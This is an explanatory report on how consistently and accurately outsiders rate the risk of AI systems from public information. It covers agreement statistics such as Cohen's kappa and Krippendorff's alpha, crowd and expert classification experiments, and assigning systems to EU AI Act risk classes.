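# How reliable are outsiders' risk ratings of AI systems based on public information?

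## What outsider risk ratings are and how agreement is measured

An outsider risk rating is a class, code, score or grade that someone gives to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to the company that develops it, using only public information. Most raters are academic researchers, non-profit organisations and regulators. They read model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits), company policies, news reports and research papers. A regulator who has obtained a company's internal files no longer counts as an outsider.

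The value of such a rating depends on whether another rater, working separately, would have given the same one, and on whether it fits the facts, including facts that only the company knows. Raters can agree on a rating that does not fit the facts.

### Kinds of rating

A risk class is one of a few categories that a rater can assign to a system. For example, someone who reads about software that ranks job applicants might put it in the high-risk class of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

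Incident codes describe an event. For example, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and a coder working from the news story might record the harm as "financial loss". Other schemes code the response to an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to AI incidents into 32 categories and uses the Air Canada case as an example of compensation.

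The simplest rating of a developer is a yes/no indicator. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) rated each of ten companies on 100 such indicators, including whether the company discloses the size of its model. An ordered score allows finer distinctions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rated developers' reports from 0, for no evaluation reported, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it properly. A letter grade condenses the most information. For example, an expert might read everything a company has published about safety and give it a C+.

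Some of these ratings measure danger and others measure disclosure, and readers easily confuse the two. For example, a score of zero on "discloses model size" means that a company hasn't published its model's size. It doesn't indicate how large or safe the model is.

### From public document to rating

Raters first have to find the evidence, and they can disagree because they find different documents. Bommasani and colleagues wrote a search protocol and set a cut-off date of 15 September 2023 because company web pages change. Even so, a common cause of disagreement between their scorers was that one had overlooked a relevant document. Popchanovska and colleagues represented each incident by a single article, usually the first one linked in an incident database. A coder who read a follow-up story could learn of a lawsuit or an apology that came after the first article was published.

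Reading the sources also introduces errors. Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model extract the reported actions from each article, and most of the unfaithful extractions had dropped the article's hedging or attribution. If "the company said it would hire moderators" becomes "the company hired moderators", the next person codes an action that may never have happened.

The rater then applies a rubric, meaning written criteria for which evidence earns which rating. Much depends on how the rubric treats vague statements. Bommasani and colleagues gave no point for them, which leaves each scorer to judge how vague is too vague. Rubrics also differ on how to score a company that openly says it did not do something, such as test for bias. Bommasani and colleagues generally awarded the point, since they were studying openness. Reuel and colleagues set the score at 0, although they met no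 such case. Careful raters using these two rubrics could therefore score the same statement at opposite ends of the scale.

A rubric can contradict itself. One rule in Popchanovska and colleagues' scheme assigns a regulator's fine to the legal and regulatory category and reserves the compensation category for other payments, but their worked example of a $10 million fine from a data protection authority carries both labels. Two careful coders will disagree if one follows the rule and the other follows the example.

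The last step is to combine the scores, and the result depends on how they are weighted. In the 2023 index, OpenAI finished one point ahead of Stability AI when every indicator counted equally. If the scores are instead averaged over the index's 13 major dimensions of transparency, the two companies tie at 47 percent. Matching totals can also hide disagreement between scorers. Two scorers could each give a company 50 points out of 100 while differing on 20 of the indicators, ten in each direction.

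For that reason, studies of agreement need double scoring, in which two raters score the same items separately before they compare notes. Bommasani and colleagues had two researchers score every indicator, then discuss their differences and settle on one score. In the company response that followed, each developer saw its draft scores and could contest them. Only the scores from before the discussion can show how far the raters agreed on their own.

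### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same thing the same rating. Validity is the extent to which a rating matches the facts it is meant to describe. Bommasani and colleagues addressed the two separately. They used a search protocol to make the scoring consistent, and they gave the companies a chance to object so that the scores would be accurate.

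Agreement between raters is less closely tied to accuracy than it seems, because it sets a minimum number of errors but no useful maximum. Suppose two raters sort the same 100 systems into high-risk and not high-risk, and they agree on 90. If every system has one right answer, exactly one rater is wrong about each of the other 10, so their 200 ratings contain at least 10 errors. If both raters were also wrong about all 90 systems they agreed on, there would be 190 errors.

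Shared error is a real danger here because the raters use the same source. Suppose a news story about a chatbot that gave harmful advice reports only that the company apologized, although its engineers also retrained the model that week. Two coders who read the story both record that the company made no technical change, so they agree perfectly but are both wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their own material has this gap, because lawsuits and fines reach the press, whereas retraining, engineering fixes and changes to monitoring are mostly recorded in unpublished documents. They add that their agreement results do not establish that every classification is correct. Averaging ratings from more coders would make a grade more stable but would not supply the missing information.

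How much this matters depends on what the rating claims. A thorough outsider can fully determine from the public record whether a company has published the size of its model. But if the record doesn't mention a test for some danger, the outsider can't tell whether the company ran one. Reuel and colleagues state that they assessed only whether evaluations were reported, not whether they were sound.

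The natural check on the validity of an outsider's rating is what the developer or deployer knows about its own system but has not published. This is a better standard than another outsider's opinion, but it is imperfect, partly because developers do not know everything about their products. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power will not reveal even the postal area of their data centres, which makes environmental impact hard to work out. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model for anyone to download may not know how people use it. Insiders also have reasons to withhold or slant information. Another developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing so as not to look bad. When an outsider's rating and a company's account conflict, the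 company's account needs checking as well.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same rating. It can mislead when one category is common. Bland shows this with invented observers in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of his 2015 textbook of medical statistics. Observer A answers "no" for 80 of 100 items. Observer C answers "no" every time without looking. A and C agree on 80 percent of the items, the same share as A and observer B, who does distinguish between items.

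Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement as a proportion, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. In Bland's example, kappa is 0.37 between A and B, and 0 between A and C.

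In the example of 100 systems and 90 agreements, if the raters agreed that 10 systems were high-risk and 80 were not, and their 10 disagreements split evenly, then each rater called 15 systems high-risk and 85 not. The probability that both say "high" by chance is 0.15 × 0.15, and the probability that both say "not" is 0.85 × 0.85, so Pe is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61.

If the agreements are instead split 45 and 45, each rater uses each class half the time, Pe drops to 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.80. The last row of the table shows the most extreme imbalance, with no system that both raters call high-risk.

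| Both say high-risk | Both say not | Disagreements | Percent agreement | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The lower figures are informative. In the middle row, at least one rater calls 20 systems high-risk, and the raters agree on only half of those. For finding high-risk systems, the 90 percent figure overstates the raters' reliability.

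Kappa can also be unfair in the other direction. Bland works through a simple model in which each rater is right with the same probability whatever the item. If two raters are each right 90 percent of the time and half the systems are truly high-risk, his formula gives a kappa of 0.64. If only one system in ten is high-risk, the same two raters, no less skilled, get 0.39. A low kappa may therefore reflect the mix of cases more than the quality of the raters. (The model also treats the raters' mistakes as independent of each other, which is just what a shared and incomplete document undermines.)

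The choice of sample can therefore affect kappa. A study that deliberately includes extra examples of rare categories tends to report a higher kappa than it would have with a random sample. There is good reason to include them, since rare categories might otherwise hardly appear. Popchanovska and colleagues drew their validation sample this way, so their kappas are probably somewhat higher than they would be for the whole collection.

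### Ordered scales and more than two raters

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally. That suits unordered categories such as types of harm, but on a scale from 0 to 3, ratings of 2 and 3 are closer to agreement than ratings of 0 and 3. Cohen (1968) introduced weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close and applies the same correction for chance as ordinary kappa.

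The analyst has to choose how much credit to give ratings that differ. MedCalc's *Inter-rater agreement*, an online calculator, describes two common schemes. For ratings i steps apart on a scale with k categories, linear weights give a credit of 1 − i/(k − 1), and quadratic weights give 1 − i²/(k − 1)². On a four-category scale from 0 to 3, a one-step difference gets a credit of 0.67 under linear weights and 0.89 under quadratic weights. A three-step difference gets no credit under either.

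The same ratings can give very different kappas depending on how disagreements are weighted. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, examined two neurologists who had sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. On the 149 records from Winnipeg, they chose the same class 64 times, or 43 percent. Of the 85 disagreements, 64 were by one class. The ratings give an ordinary kappa of 0.21, a linearly weighted kappa of 0.38 and a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.52.

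Cohen's kappa also needs the same two raters throughout, and projects that rate AI systems often cannot arrange that. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many raters. Krippendorff's alpha goes further, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) lists its advantages: it takes any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and works on ordered as well as unordered scales. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

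α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how heavily a gap between two ratings counts, much as with weighted kappa. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) shows that alpha has the same form as the kappa family if every disagreement counts the same. In that case, alpha is also 0.61 for the 100 systems with 10 agreed high-risk cases. Reuel and colleagues used the ordinal version of alpha because their 16 volunteers scored reports from 0 to 3, with different pairs double-scoring different items.

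### Several labels at once

An incident can carry several codes. Suppose one coder tags a news story with "investigation", "apology" and "feature removed", and another tags it with "investigation", "feature removed" and "lawsuit". Calling this a disagreement throws away the two labels they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared labels by the number of different labels that either coder used:

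J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Here that is two out of four, or 0.5. It runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets.

Agreement over many incidents can be summarised in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose two coders give one incident the same single label, and on another they share one of the five labels they used between them. The index is 1 for the first incident and 0.2 for the second, so the mean is 0.6. The pooled index adds up the labels across both incidents first, which gives two shared out of six, or 0.33. Pooling gives more weight to incidents with more labels, which are usually harder to code.

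The Jaccard index does not correct for chance, and it excludes labels that neither coder used. Kappa, computed label by label, counts the absence of a label from both coders' work as agreement, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The two measures can therefore differ on the same data. For one set of labels from two annotators, Popchanovska and colleagues obtained a pooled Jaccard index of 0.66 and a pooled kappa of 0.76.

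### Reading the numbers

Studies often translate a kappa into words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who labelled 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. The cut-offs are not based on evidence about consequences. Another widely used version, by the statistician Douglas Altman, replaces "substantial" with "good". For Krippendorff's alpha, *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) cites a rule of thumb that a value of at least 0.667 is needed to draw any conclusions from the data. A value of 0.65 could therefore be called substantial, good or inadequate, depending on the convention. Bland says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the rating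 will be used. A level that is adequate for counting trends across thousands of incidents may be far too low for deciding one company's legal duties.

Labels such as "fair" and "almost perfect" also suggest more precision than small samples allow. By Bland's approximate formula, the kappa of 0.61 from 100 systems has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.84, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". The interval for the kappa of 0.80 is about 0.68 to 0.92, so the two intervals overlap.

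Comparing figures across studies is riskier still. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, drew on 20 agreement measures to analyse four data sets, using those that fitted each one. For an artificial data set in which four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.92, or from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Some of the spread came from measures designed for a different type of scale, but those that suited the data still ranged from 0.10 to 0.92.

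Measured agreement also depends on the number of categories. If the two neurologists' four classes are merged into two, with certain and probable cases in one and possible and doubtful cases in the other, agreement on the Winnipeg records rises from 43 to 74 percent and kappa from 0.21 to 0.41, even though the diagnoses are the same. A study that sorts AI systems into two classes will therefore tend to report higher agreement than one that uses ten, and the higher figure doesn't prove that its raters are better or its rubric clearer. A fair comparison needs the same measure, the same categories and a similar mix of cases. If a study publishes its full table of who rated what, readers can at least recompute the figure they need.

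## Experiments in which strangers classify AI systems from a short description

An experiment that gives every rater the same short text rules out disagreements caused by raters finding different documents. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a large early experiment of this kind from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group.

### The CSET experiment

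Aiken ran the survey in two rounds, in September and December 2020. In total, 361 people made 1,831 classifications. She recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only US residents with at least a high school education. Of the participants, 13 percent reported high familiarity with AI. Participants took a little under 11 minutes on average to finish the whole survey.

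The systems were all real and included the Aegis missile defence system, a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, a credit-scoring system and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Each description was a few sentences long and based on general public information, although developers wrote or checked a couple of them. Each respondent classified a handful of systems using one of four frameworks.

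Frameworks A, B and C grew out of talks with the US Department of Homeland Security and have two dimensions. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person. Impact is how serious the consequences of its decisions could be. For example, impact is high if a decision could lead to death or violate civil rights, and medium if it could cause financial harm. The three frameworks share these impact levels but name the levels of autonomy differently:

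| What the system does in normal operation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and acts without a person | High | Significant | Action |
| Predicts or recommends, and a person acts | Medium | Some | Decision |
| Flags information, and a person decides and acts | Low | Minimal | Perception |
| Nothing without a person | None | (no such level) | (no such level) |

Framework D is an early version of a classification framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It groups nine dimensions, including autonomy and impact, under the system's context, input, model and output.

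Aiken counted a system's classification on a dimension as consistent if at least 65 percent of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65 percent chose the level a group of experts had chosen. Consistency is a measure of reliability. Accuracy in this sense is only a rough guide to validity, because the experts were mostly outsiders too.

### Which features respondents agreed on

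Under framework C, 44 percent of the classifications were consistent (five of eight for impact and two of eight for autonomy). Under framework D, 51 percent were consistent, but most of D's dimensions don't appear in C. On autonomy and impact alone, the figure for D was 43 percent, almost the same as for C.

Aiken's results for D show large differences between dimensions:

| Part of framework D | Dimension | Systems classified consistently, out of 7 |
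|---|---|---|
| Context | Industrial sector | 4 |
| Context | Impact on people | 5 |
| Context | Whether the activity is critical | 5 |
| Context | Type of user | 5 |
| Input | How the data are collected | 3 |
| Input | How the data are structured | 2 |
| Model | How the model acquires its abilities | 1 |
| Output | Task | 6 |
| Output | Autonomy | 1 |

Respondents did well on what a system is for and who uses it, but badly on how it works. For three of the seven systems, their answers about data structure were no better than random. The high score for tasks may be partly due to the format, since respondents could tick several tasks for one system.

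Aiken also calculated how often each person matched the experts, which averaged 51 percent across all frameworks. The rate was lowest, at 43 percent, among people who used framework A without a rubric. Under framework C, it was 73 percent for impact and 48 percent for autonomy. Someone choosing at random among C's three levels would match the experts a third of the time, so 48 percent is a modest improvement on guessing.

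The distinctions between levels of autonomy are fine. The survey questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, gives worked examples for framework C. It assigns decision autonomy to a product that scans network traffic for malware and sends administrators a report of its predictions. It assigns perception autonomy to a product that scans a dataset for personal information and sends a report of possible matches. Both products scan something and report to a person, who then acts, so a rater has to notice that the first "predicts" and the second "flags".

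The top impact level is easier to recognise, at least in extreme cases. Under frameworks B and C, 94 percent of the possible pairs of respondents agreed on the impact of Aegis, which fires at incoming missiles. The lowest agreement was 28 percent, under framework A with its rubric, for the autonomy of a search-and-rescue detector and of a tool that scores the quality of face images. Since A has four levels of autonomy, pairs who picked at random would agree 25 percent of the time.

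### What the rubric and the level names changed

The rubric was a grid with autonomy down the side, impact across the top, and a one-sentence description of each combination in its cell. In the first round, everyone read the same definitions of framework A, but only about half could consult the grid while classifying. Those who could were more consistent and matched the experts significantly more often. This is the clearest comparison in the experiment because nothing else varied between the two groups. The grid mostly condensed definitions that respondents had already read, so it probably helped because they could see the text while choosing.

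The evidence for descriptive level names is weaker. Aiken reports that respondents classified autonomy better when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were called "high", "medium" and "low". However, compared with A, the second-round frameworks also had shorter definitions and worked examples, dropped the "no autonomy" level, and covered fewer systems.

Comparing frameworks B and C isolates the effect of the autonomy levels' names, because the questionnaire defines those levels in identical words. Aiken found similar individual accuracy under both frameworks. Classifications were more consistent under C, but she attributes most of that difference to impact, for which the two frameworks had the same levels and definitions. New names for the autonomy levels are unlikely to have improved agreement on impact. With only eight systems in each framework, chance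 could explain much of the difference. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* is more cautious, reporting "some evidence" that descriptive levels help.

### A majority that disagreed with the experts

Caster, which predicts harmful drug interactions, was the only system whose autonomy respondents classified consistently under framework D. Most respondents (76 percent) rated its autonomy as medium, but the experts rated it as low.

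According to the description, Caster predicts interactions and scientists evaluate its output. Framework D has the same four autonomy levels as A. In A, medium covers systems that offer predictions or recommendations for a person to judge, and low covers systems that only flag information. The majority's answer therefore fits the wording of the description well. The experts' answer is defensible if Caster's output is closer to raw material for research than to a recommendation. More facts about Caster might not resolve the disagreement, which is largely about where one level ends and the next begins.

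The expert key as a whole deserves some doubt. Usually three to five people classified each system, though the minimum was one. They came from CSET and the OECD's expert network, the two groups that had helped to develop the frameworks, and they also reviewed the descriptions. They disagreed about some systems and had to settle on one answer without full knowledge of the product. For these reasons, Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker of her two measures. The individual accuracy of 51 percent is how often members of the public agreed with a small group of specialists, which may differ from how often they classified the systems correctly.

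### The crowd, the sample and the threshold

Crowd workers don't usually rate AI systems, but Aiken also tested eleven US government staff. The staff matched the experts on 58 percent of their classifications, compared with 52 percent for the crowd workers. They were consistent on 57 percent of impact classifications and 29 percent of autonomy classifications, much like the crowd workers under framework C. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing in their results suggests that expertise removes the difficulty of classifying autonomy.

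Specialists have since also struggled to agree on a related task. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. The procedure included extra reviews to keep ratings of the same task close together, so fully independent ratings might have agreed less.

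The small number of systems also limits Aiken's comparisons. Under framework C, one additional consistent classification would have raised the score by six percentage points. Her ranking also depends on which systems are included. On the five systems that all four frameworks covered, C scored 60 percent and ranked first.

Each system also had few raters. In the group that used framework A with its rubric, each person classified five of 15 systems, so about 28 people classified each system. A result of 65 percent from 28 people has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points.

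Aiken chose the 65 percent threshold to be fairly confident of a true majority. When she lowered it to anything above 50 percent, the share of consistent autonomy classifications more than doubled under B and C and tripled under D. Many of the "inconsistent" cases therefore had a narrow majority, and respondents agreed more than one would conclude from the main figures.

However, 65 percent agreement is a low standard for calling ratings "consistent". If 65 percent of raters choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, the probability that two randomly chosen raters agree is 0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175², or about 48 percent. Even on an item that the experiment counted as a success, a regulator who asked two raters would get conflicting answers about half the time.

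### Descriptions that leave out the use or the technology

Respondents agreed less when a description didn't say what the system was for. The clearest case was the face-image tool, whose description said that it scores the quality of a face image and that developers of facial recognition use the score, but didn't name a sector. Respondents placed the tool in sectors ranging from information and communication to public administration, whereas a large majority placed the credit-scoring system in finance.

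When a description gives few details, raters may judge the technology's reputation more than the product. In the survey, 64 percent of respondents said that the face-image tool posed a risk to fundamental human rights, although the description mentioned only developers refining their technology. Aiken suggests that public debate about facial recognition may have influenced respondents.

The poor results on data and models, by contrast, stem partly from respondents' lack of technical training and partly from scarce information. According to the OECD account, classifying these features takes more detail than the public usually has, because the systems are proprietary or technically complex.

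Frameworks A, B and C also gave respondents no way to answer "not enough information". Anyone who couldn't tell had to guess, and the guesses counted as ordinary disagreement. Such an option can reveal where information is lacking. In the evaluation behind *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), experts checked a language model's classification of 138 uses of AI by legal risk class. They disputed 14 of the model's low-risk labels on the ground that there was too little information to assign any label.

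In a small exercise reported in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used the same fixed set of evidence to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 60 percent of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 percent. Their disagreements clustered in cases where a document described a control but the evidence contained nothing they could inspect directly, such as a configuration file.

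*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports a pilot that rated the autonomy of AI agents by inspecting their code instead of relying on descriptions. Code is firmer evidence than a short description, but outsiders can inspect it only when it is public.

### Rating harms that have not happened

Aiken's respondents classified what a system is and does, whereas *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of what might go wrong. Farsight is a tool that prompts people to think about harms while they build an application on a language model. In a test of the tool, 42 Google employees together listed 895 different harms that could result from an email summariser, an article summariser, a toxicity classifier and a maths tutor.

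Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged the list. Four had co-written the study, but none knew which harms had come from Farsight users. Three raters judged each harm. They rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with two statements: that the harm was likely to occur for the people concerned, and that it would affect them severely.

The mean weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely above chance. A figure caption in the study gives 0.11 and 0.10 instead. Agreement was this low even though the quadratic weights gave most of the credit for scores one step apart. For severity, kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.31 across pairs, so no two of the seven raters agreed well.

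One participant wrote that a wrong article summary might harm journalists' reputations. The three raters scored its likelihood 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4. Another harm was that students might use the maths tutor to cheat and so lose opportunities to learn. The raters scored its likelihood 4, 1 and 3. A developer who asked only one rater could have been told that cheating was almost certain or very unlikely.

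The kappas may somewhat understate the raters' agreement. In the sample of harms that Wang and colleagues published, 3 is the most common score, which tends to lower kappa. All three raters gave the same score to many of these harms. Even so, the ratings did little to separate more serious harms from less serious ones, as such a scale is meant to do.

People who used Farsight thought of more harms, but those harms did not differ significantly in average likelihood or severity from the harms people found with existing guides. The ratings are so noisy that they could hide a real difference. Wang and colleagues describe them as only an initial step in evaluating the harms.

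### Why likelihood and severity divide raters

People don't always agree more on visible features than on consequences. Aiken's respondents agreed more on impact, a kind of severity, than on autonomy. Her impact levels named specific outcomes, such as death or financial harm, and respondents judged only whether these could happen. Her systems also ranged from a board game to missile defence. Farsight's raters had no definition of "severely" and were comparing the everyday risks of four fairly ordinary applications. The two studies also used different measures of agreement, so their figures can't show how much harder one task was than the other.

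Likelihood is especially hard to judge without a stated population and period. If one summary in a thousand is badly misleading, any particular reader is unlikely to be harmed, but someone almost certainly will be. Two raters who agree on that error rate could still give opposite scores.

The missing use case is a problem here too, because raters have to imagine how people will use the product. When Farsight suggested that a personnel department might screen applicants with the toxicity classifier, some participants imagined it scanning social media, while others could only imagine it scanning cover letters. Participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. Some thought it important that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind, while others rejected the idea that an application could harm people who don't use it.

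Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) argue in *LITMUS* that some of this disagreement is legitimate. In their view, a claim that a risk is relevant to a certain use depends partly on evidence and partly on which harms a person thinks worth considering. It therefore can't be true or false in the way that a claim about a past event can, and two equally informed experts may differ.

Three experts checked 50 outputs of a risk-assessment tool, with mean pairwise agreement of 72 percent. Agreement was 87 percent on whether a risk scenario fitted the described use, but 62 percent on whether the tool had correctly labelled a text as supporting or contradicting the risk. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the majority answered "correct" to the first question in 49 of 50 cases, which makes agreement by chance very likely.

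Raters with the same training and a detailed rubric can still disagree because their values differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and a score near 0 means the raters don't distinguish the items in the same way. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores would give a stable number that matched none of these views. However, the psychiatrists rated single responses, and raters might find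 it easier or harder to agree on a whole system.

Some severity ratings are more reliable than these. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), several language models judged medical answers written by other models. They agreed fairly well on severity for risks that show in the wording, such as a stated dose, with an alpha of up to 0.71. Alpha fell to 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines, both of which take clinical judgement to assess. In those two categories the judges disagreed about as much on whether the problem was present at all, so their difficulty was more in recognising the problem than in grading it.

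*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a five-level severity scale. One limitation it lists is that raters may find it easier to imagine the thresholds for a security breach than for a gradual social change.

### A newer experiment with laypeople

*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Aiken's survey, but it is larger and asks about risk directly. Its 1,421 respondents in Germany, France, Spain and the United States judged 48 AI systems. Authors with legal training had already assigned each system to a risk class under the AI Act and excluded any they couldn't classify clearly. Respondents rated all 48 as moderately risky, whatever their legal class.

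Lima and colleagues suggest that this result may arise because people can't tell more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, or because they believe every AI system needs some regulation. The study compares average public opinion with a legal classification, so it doesn't directly measure whether two respondents would give the same system the same rating.

Aiken's survey shows a hint of the same pattern. Her respondents were reluctant to call any AI system's activity non-critical, and did so consistently only for AlphaGo Zero. People who see some danger in every system can agree closely and still give a regulator little help in deciding which to inspect first.

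## Assigning systems to the risk classes of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system's class depends on a series of legal tests, not on how dangerous people think it is. Most accounts of the Act use four classes: prohibited (or unacceptable-risk), high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. The limited class is an awkward fit. It consists of systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell users they are talking to a machine, but a high-risk system can have the same duties. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, leave it out because legal scholars have argued that it isn't a separate level of risk. Two raters who must each pick one class for a high-risk chatbot could therefore choose differently and both have a case. (General-purpose models have their own classes, which depend partly on the computing power that went into training.)

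### The decision path

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) turns the Act into a sequence of questions, which two legal experts checked. The table follows the same order and adds the facts an outsider may lack at each step.

| Step | Legal test | Facts an outsider may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2) | Is the system on the EU market, or do people use its output there? Does an exemption apply, such as military use or scientific research? | Where customers use the output; whether a research prototype is in real use |
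| Definition (Article 3) | Does the software infer its outputs with some autonomy, beyond following fixed rules? | How the software works |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Is the system meant for a banned practice, such as social scoring? | Intended purpose; place of use; likely harm |
| Product law (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Is the AI a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment? | The AI's role in the product; the approval procedure |
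| Listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Is the system meant for a listed use, such as screening job applicants? | Intended purpose; who uses the system, and on whom |
| Exceptions (Article 6(3)) | Does a system with a listed use nevertheless pose no significant risk? | How far the output affects decisions; whether the system profiles people |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Does the system interact with people, generate content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data? | Little, unless the system runs in the background |

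A system is high-risk if the answer to either the product-law or the listed-use question is "yes", unless an exception applies to the listed use. A system that is in scope but meets none of the later tests is minimal-risk.

A system's risk class depends most on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that providers are responsible for describing this purpose clearly. Outsiders can read the sales material, which tends to be broad, but often can't see the instructions or technical documentation. On a sales page, "insights into your workforce" could describe a tool for planning office space or one for deciding whom to dismiss.

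Some prohibitions also have exceptions that depend on purpose. For example, Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The same software could therefore be illegal in one workplace and high-risk in another. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the rater has to estimate harm as well as identify the practice.

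Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk, despite having a listed use, because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. An outsider who reads that a tool "supports recruiters" can't tell whether it sorts files into folders or decides who gets an interview. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose their method of measuring risk, or adjust the features it measures, to get a lower class.

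### Who settles the class, and when the duties start

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Borderline systems may therefore have no settled classification to check a rating against.

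The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start of two new prohibitions. Until the high-risk duties take effect, researchers can't check an outsider's "high-risk" label against an enforcement record.

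### Company systems classified from public descriptions

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in business, classified 106 systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, logistics and human resources (*AI Act*, 2023). Its raters relied on descriptions from public sources, much as any outsider would, and mainly used the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act.

The raters put 19 of the 106 systems (18 percent) in the high-risk class and 44 (42 percent) in the low-risk class, and judged one to be possibly prohibited. They couldn't classify the other 42 (40 percent), so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent.

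The difficulty of classifying systems varied by business function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. One common problem was deciding whether a company legally required to look for fraud or money laundering does so "on behalf of" law enforcement, which would make its software high-risk.

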